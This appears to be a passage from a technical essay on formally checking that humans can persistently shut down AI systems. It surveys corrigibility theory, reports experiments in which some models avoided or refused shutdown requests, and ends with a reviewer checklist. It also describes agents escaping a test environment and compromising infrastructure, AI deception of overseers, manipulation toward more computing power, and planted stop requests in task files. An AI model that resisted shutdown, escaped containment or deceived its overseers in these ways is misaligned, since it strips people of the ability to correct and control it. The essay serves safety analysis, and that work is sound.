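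Soares and colleagues also wrote five formal requirements about the AI's incentives. They prove that if the AI values being shut down too little, it has reason to prevent the button press, even if doing so somewhat hinders its normal goal. If it values being shut down too much, it has reason to cause the press, perhaps by deliberately doing harm to alarm its programmers. These incentives do not affect whether the ATL formula is true.

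Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a causal model instead of a game. The AI makes a decision, the human may then request shutdown, the AI decides whether to obey, and the system, including any agents it has created, does or does not shut down. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep its user talking, which might influence whether the user asks it to stop, or open a new window when told to close. They define three conditions:

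- *Obedience*: if somebody sets the request to "shut down", the system shuts down with probability 1.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, they should expect a better result from shutting the AI down than from letting it continue.
- *Caution*: shutting the AI down has an expected value of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral outcome.

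An AI that obeys, is cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant is *shutdown instructable*. Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI has an expected value of at least zero for the human. ATL has no counterpart to this result because its formulas do not express what is good for anybody.

Obedience comes closest to the ATL formula, since both depend on what would happen if somebody asked for a shutdown, but obedience is a property of one AI policy and one request. If a request worked at every reachable moment under every policy the AI could adopt, the humans would have persistent shutdown ability. They can also have that ability when some requests would fail, because the formula allows slower methods, such as restoring a connection first.

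Carey and Everitt also analyse *non-obstruction*, an idea from Alexander Turner. Roughly, if the humans came to want something else and acted accordingly, the AI should still leave them at least as well off as shutting it down would. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under all changes that leave the human's vigilance intact. A chatbot that manipulates its user, infers what the user really wants and then does the opposite of what the user asks can produce good results, but it is obstructive because a user who wanted it to follow instructions would have no way to get that.

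Vigilance and caution depend on the human's true values. As Carey and Everitt point out, a developer who could write those down could build an AI to pursue them directly, and would have much less need for instructions. Because the ATL formula needs only a list of the states in which the AI is off, a program can check it, but its truth doesn't show that a shutdown would be wise.

### A switch that is no worse than before

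Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an AI's goals so that five separate scores count in strict order of priority. The second score, *switch-access preservation*, is

U₂ = −|p₀ − p₁|

where p₁ is the probability, on the AI's own beliefs, that the off switch works after its move, and p₀ is the same probability if it had done nothing. The score is highest, at zero, when the AI leaves that probability unchanged.

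The main difference from the ATL formula is the comparison with doing nothing. If the connection to the switch decays by itself, an AI that stands by loses no points, even though the formula for persistent shutdown ability is false. Because U₂ uses the absolute difference, an AI that repairs the connection loses points for changing the probability, although Soares and colleagues would want it to make the repair.

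The definitions give these results for four simple systems. In the last two, nobody can disable the switch, which permanently cuts the AI's power.

| System | Persistent shutdown ability | Soares and colleagues' conditions | Obedience | Switch-access preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI could resist a press but always complies | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The switch decays, and the AI neither repairs nor reports it | no | no | until it fails | yes |
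| The AI ignores spoken requests to stop | yes | no | no, for spoken requests | yes |
| The AI deceives the humans so that they never press | yes | no | yes | yes |

Other parts of the definitions do cover the last case. The humans are not vigilant, and Nayebi's third score penalises false statements.

For longer interactions, Nayebi adds a *control meter*, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with each action by an amount the designer assigns according to the action's risk. A corrigible AI may not disable or hide the switch, or raise the expected loss of control above what it would be if the AI did nothing, and every agent it creates must meet the same conditions. The meter resembles steps to loss, which a program computes from the model, but it depends on the designer's estimates. Nayebi proves that, as long as no safety violation occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level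 λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). This guarantee is weak, since the bound is 99.6% for λ = 0.9 and 100 rounds.

### Guarantees without a time limit

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every AI program and every environment, whether the AI will ever violate these conditions. The proof reduces the halting problem to this question. He has in mind an AI that an attacker has modified, so nobody can rely on its original goals.

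An ATL checker can determine whether a claim about all later times holds, but only for a finite model. A program with unlimited memory is not a finite model, so someone has to show that the model covers everything the program can do. Nayebi's theorem implies that no general method can show this for every program. Developers can make this argument easier by limiting what the system can do, for example with a shield that permits only listed actions.

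Nayebi avoids the problem by fixing the number of steps in advance. He proves that a randomised program can then check safety in polynomial time, and that the verifier can be convinced without seeing the model's weights or its users' data. He describes this as accepting statistical guarantees instead of absolute ones. In ATL, the corresponding requirement is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G≤n⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, which is true exactly when steps to loss is greater than n. The certificate covers only n steps, so an AI that behaves well for n steps and cuts the connection on the next would pass. The operators therefore have to renew the certificate while they still have time to act on a bad result.

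### When nobody presses the button

In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. He died ten days later. Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, though the people there had the ability to stop the escalator throughout that time.

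Nobody had persuaded those riders not to press, but an AI could persuade people not to shut it down. Even without persuasion, people may be tempted to keep enjoying an AI's benefits instead of telling it to shut down, as Conitzer (2026) warns in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Even shutdown instructability does not exclude every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

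The formula stays true in all these cases. A modeller could represent persuasion by adding a copy of s0 in which the humans no longer have the action "press", and an AI action that leads there. Persistent shutdown ability would then be false. But it would also be false for every system whose operators somebody could conceivably persuade, which is probably every system. Counting how many people the AI would have to persuade is more useful. If an operator and a regulator can each shut the AI down alone, and the model satisfies a separate formula for each, persuading the operator is not enough to prevent shutdown.

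The formula is still worth having because it ensures that people who change their minds, or successors who were never persuaded, can shut the system down. Some evidence also suggests that the obstacle to stopping a system is often technical. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional in cases of informational, economic or societal harm, and mostly technical in cases of physical harm or involving AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain.

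### When shutdown costs too much

An AI can also remain easy to switch off while people come to need it. Carey and Everitt call this a loophole, since even a vigilant human has no reason to request the shutdown of an AI that has made itself indispensable. Their caution condition rules this out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a gradual version, in which extensive delegation erodes people's ability to decide for themselves without any single disaster. They add that delegation does not have this result if people keep real decision rights and can replace the system.

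Conitzer raises the opposite concern about dependence. He proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and making its off switch reachable only if it has dangerous capabilities. People might then come to depend on an AI that one day works out how to switch itself off.

The best reply is that "off" was too crude a label. Suppose a hospital lets an AI schedule its staff, and over the years the people who could do the job by hand retire. A press of the switch works as well as ever, so persistent shutdown ability is true throughout. Let "services" be true when the hospital can treat its patients. The requirement should then be

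⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(off ∧ services)

This means the humans will always be able to reach a state from which they can keep the AI off and the hospital running. This condition becomes false when the last qualified scheduler leaves. The EU AI Act already has a similar requirement. According to Perez, a stop button or similar procedure must bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state".

If services continue but use more and more resources, a budget is more informative. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) combines two relevant lines of work. One specifies the resources each action uses, so that a formula can require a group to reach its goal within a fixed budget, which in this paper nobody can refill. The other considers only strategies that people can write down as a short list of rules. For an off switch, the combination would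 rule out a plan that needs more backup fuel than the hospital has, or a procedure too complicated for a night shift to follow.

Users also need options short of shutdown. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and the response was to restrict the product for everybody, because there was no option between full operation and none. A similar problem arose in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

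A modeller can add propositions for a pause or a narrower set of permissions and check whether the humans can bring each about. Reversing an action is harder. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that an operation can be undone only if the designers made it preserve what is needed to reverse it. The corresponding formula is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(acted → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F undone), which can be false even in a system that humans can always shut down.

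### How much resistance to expect

If AI systems are nearly certain to comply with shutdown, many that are safe in practice will fail under the worst-case reading, and repairing them may be wasted effort. Researchers disagree about how likely AI systems are to resist.

The argument for expecting an AI agent to resist shutdown is that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Thornley (2024) proves three theorems in *The shutdown problem* about agents that meet a few conditions which look harmless. The theorems suggest that such an agent will often interfere with its shutdown button, either by keeping people from pressing it or by getting them to press it, even at some cost to its other goals.

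David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* disputes the claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and that a catastrophe would frustrate most of them. He also argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request gives the agent new information, because people who want an AI stopped may have noticed a danger. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something unpleasant off the street but drops it when told to.

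That reply assumes the agent takes the request as good evidence. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even well-aligned agents to resist shutdown. An AI that shares human goals but believes it knows more than its operators might conclude their request is a mistake.

The experiments so far are open to both readings. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and were warned that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. Three of the most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow it, GPT-5 avoided it in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that requests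 should be clear, and that a single harmless task is poor evidence about catastrophes.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested a wider range of situations. They inserted a request to stop at some point in records of AI agents at work, then recorded what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature that showed whether the request was genuine. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. No model complied every time. The highest rate of non-compliance was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

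Without the signature check, the rates on the command-line tasks were much higher for some models. Qwen's rate rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0%. Most of the non-compliant models in these runs kept working without refusing.

Some of the results support Thorstad. Non-compliance rates were low when the models could verify the request, and the most common reason models gave for continuing on the command-line tasks was that the request looked suspicious. But in the developer conversations, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, and some of these models cited unfinished work. None of the tasks involved a catastrophe, and the benchmark tests did not carry out the models' commands, so the study measures what models choose when asked, not what they could do to prevent a shutdown.

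The evidence therefore suggests that AI systems occasionally resist shutdown, and that this resistance varies greatly with the model and the setting. It doesn't justify either treating every AI as a determined adversary or removing "resist" from the AI's actions in a formal model.

The probabilistic formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥0.99[F off] still requires that the humans have a strategy that shuts the AI down with probability at least 0.99 whatever the AI does. To use measured compliance, the modeller has to replace the AI's choice between complying and resisting with a chance event, and then trust the measured rate. That rate is hard to apply to repeated requests, because a model that ignores the first request as suspicious will probably ignore the second for the same reason. Three requests in a row would then fail more often than the one time in 21,000 expected if each failed independently with probability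 3.6%. A rate measured on programming tasks also may not apply on the rare occasion when the AI has most to gain by continuing.

Thorstad also objects that protecting against shutdown resistance reduces performance. His example is a training method that makes agents indifferent to how long they run. In a small game where pressing a button lets the agent continue and collect more coins, an agent trained this way often ignores the button and ends up with fewer. Limiting what the AI can do may reduce performance less than changing its preferences. In the main example, forbidding rerouting in s1 is enough.

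An AI can also be too easy to stop. Biyani and colleagues planted stop requests in files that the models read during their tasks. The correct response was to ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, whereas Qwen never did. The formula ¬⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩F off, "an attacker cannot force a shutdown", does not detect this problem. Under the worst-case reading, it is true even of Gemini, because the AI could have ignored each request. The check has to use the deployed policy, as counterfactual ATL does, or treat the AI's reaction as a chance event.

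### Actions missing from the model

A proof covers only the actions in the formal model. Perez recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The designers had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but the agents found a way to communicate, so a proof that assumed isolation would not have applied.

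Soares and colleagues raise a related objection to restraining an AI without changing its goals. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, since a smarter system may find a way around limits that looked solid. Such a system would search for actions the modellers overlooked. Verifying a formula does not remove this risk, so there is good reason to work on the AI's goals as well. But a developer can't be sure the goals are right either, so it makes sense to check the switch without relying on them.

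Modellers can reduce the risk of omissions by giving the modelled AI more power than the real one has. If persistent shutdown ability holds against the stronger AI, it also holds against the weaker one. An action belongs in the model even if a written instruction forbids it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others, not a boundary. It also mentions a case at Amazon Web Services where an agent inherited the authority meant to enforce a rule that two people sign off on changes.

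Hazard analysis is another way to find missing transitions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a systems engineering method that traces how a controller can lose control of a process. In its example, an intelligence agency uses an AI to flag bomb threats in online chats. One scenario combines autonomous action by the AI, a sensor that the AI uses to deceive, and human controllers whose picture of the system is wrong. In ATL terms, the last two are errors about which states look alike to the humans. The agency's safeguards include checking samples of the chats the AI did not flag, which gives the humans information that doesn't depend on the AI's reports.

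The worst-case reading is an advantage when there are several AI systems. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are corrigible individually can become incorrigible as a group. Testing each agent separately would miss this, but the formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off covers it because it treats all the other players as one adversary. This helps only if the model includes the actions agents can use to help one another, such as restarting each other's programs.

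### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who receives a proof of persistent shutdown ability can ask the following questions.

1. **Formula.** Is it written out in full, with the rules for strategies, observation and memory? Does the checker give the right answers on small models where the answer is known?
2. **Off.** Does the label cover copies, sub-agents and later restarts? Can essential services continue in the states it marks?
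3. **Humans.** Who are they, do they have the legal authority to stop the system, and can they coordinate in time? Would they know which state they are in?
4. **AI actions.** For each action left out, is the AI unable to perform it, or has somebody only told it not to?
5. **Outside scrutiny.** Have people who did not build the model tried to add actions to it, and was the formula still true afterwards?
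6. **Time and cost.** What are the longest delay and the highest price of a shutdown from any reachable state?
7. **Compliance.** Does any step depend on the AI's cooperation? If so, how often did it cooperate in tests, and how similar were those tests to the intended use?
8. **Decision.** Who has to decide to press, on what evidence, and who else can press if the AI has persuaded them not to?
9. **Expiry.** Which version of the system does the proof cover, and which changes make a new check necessary?
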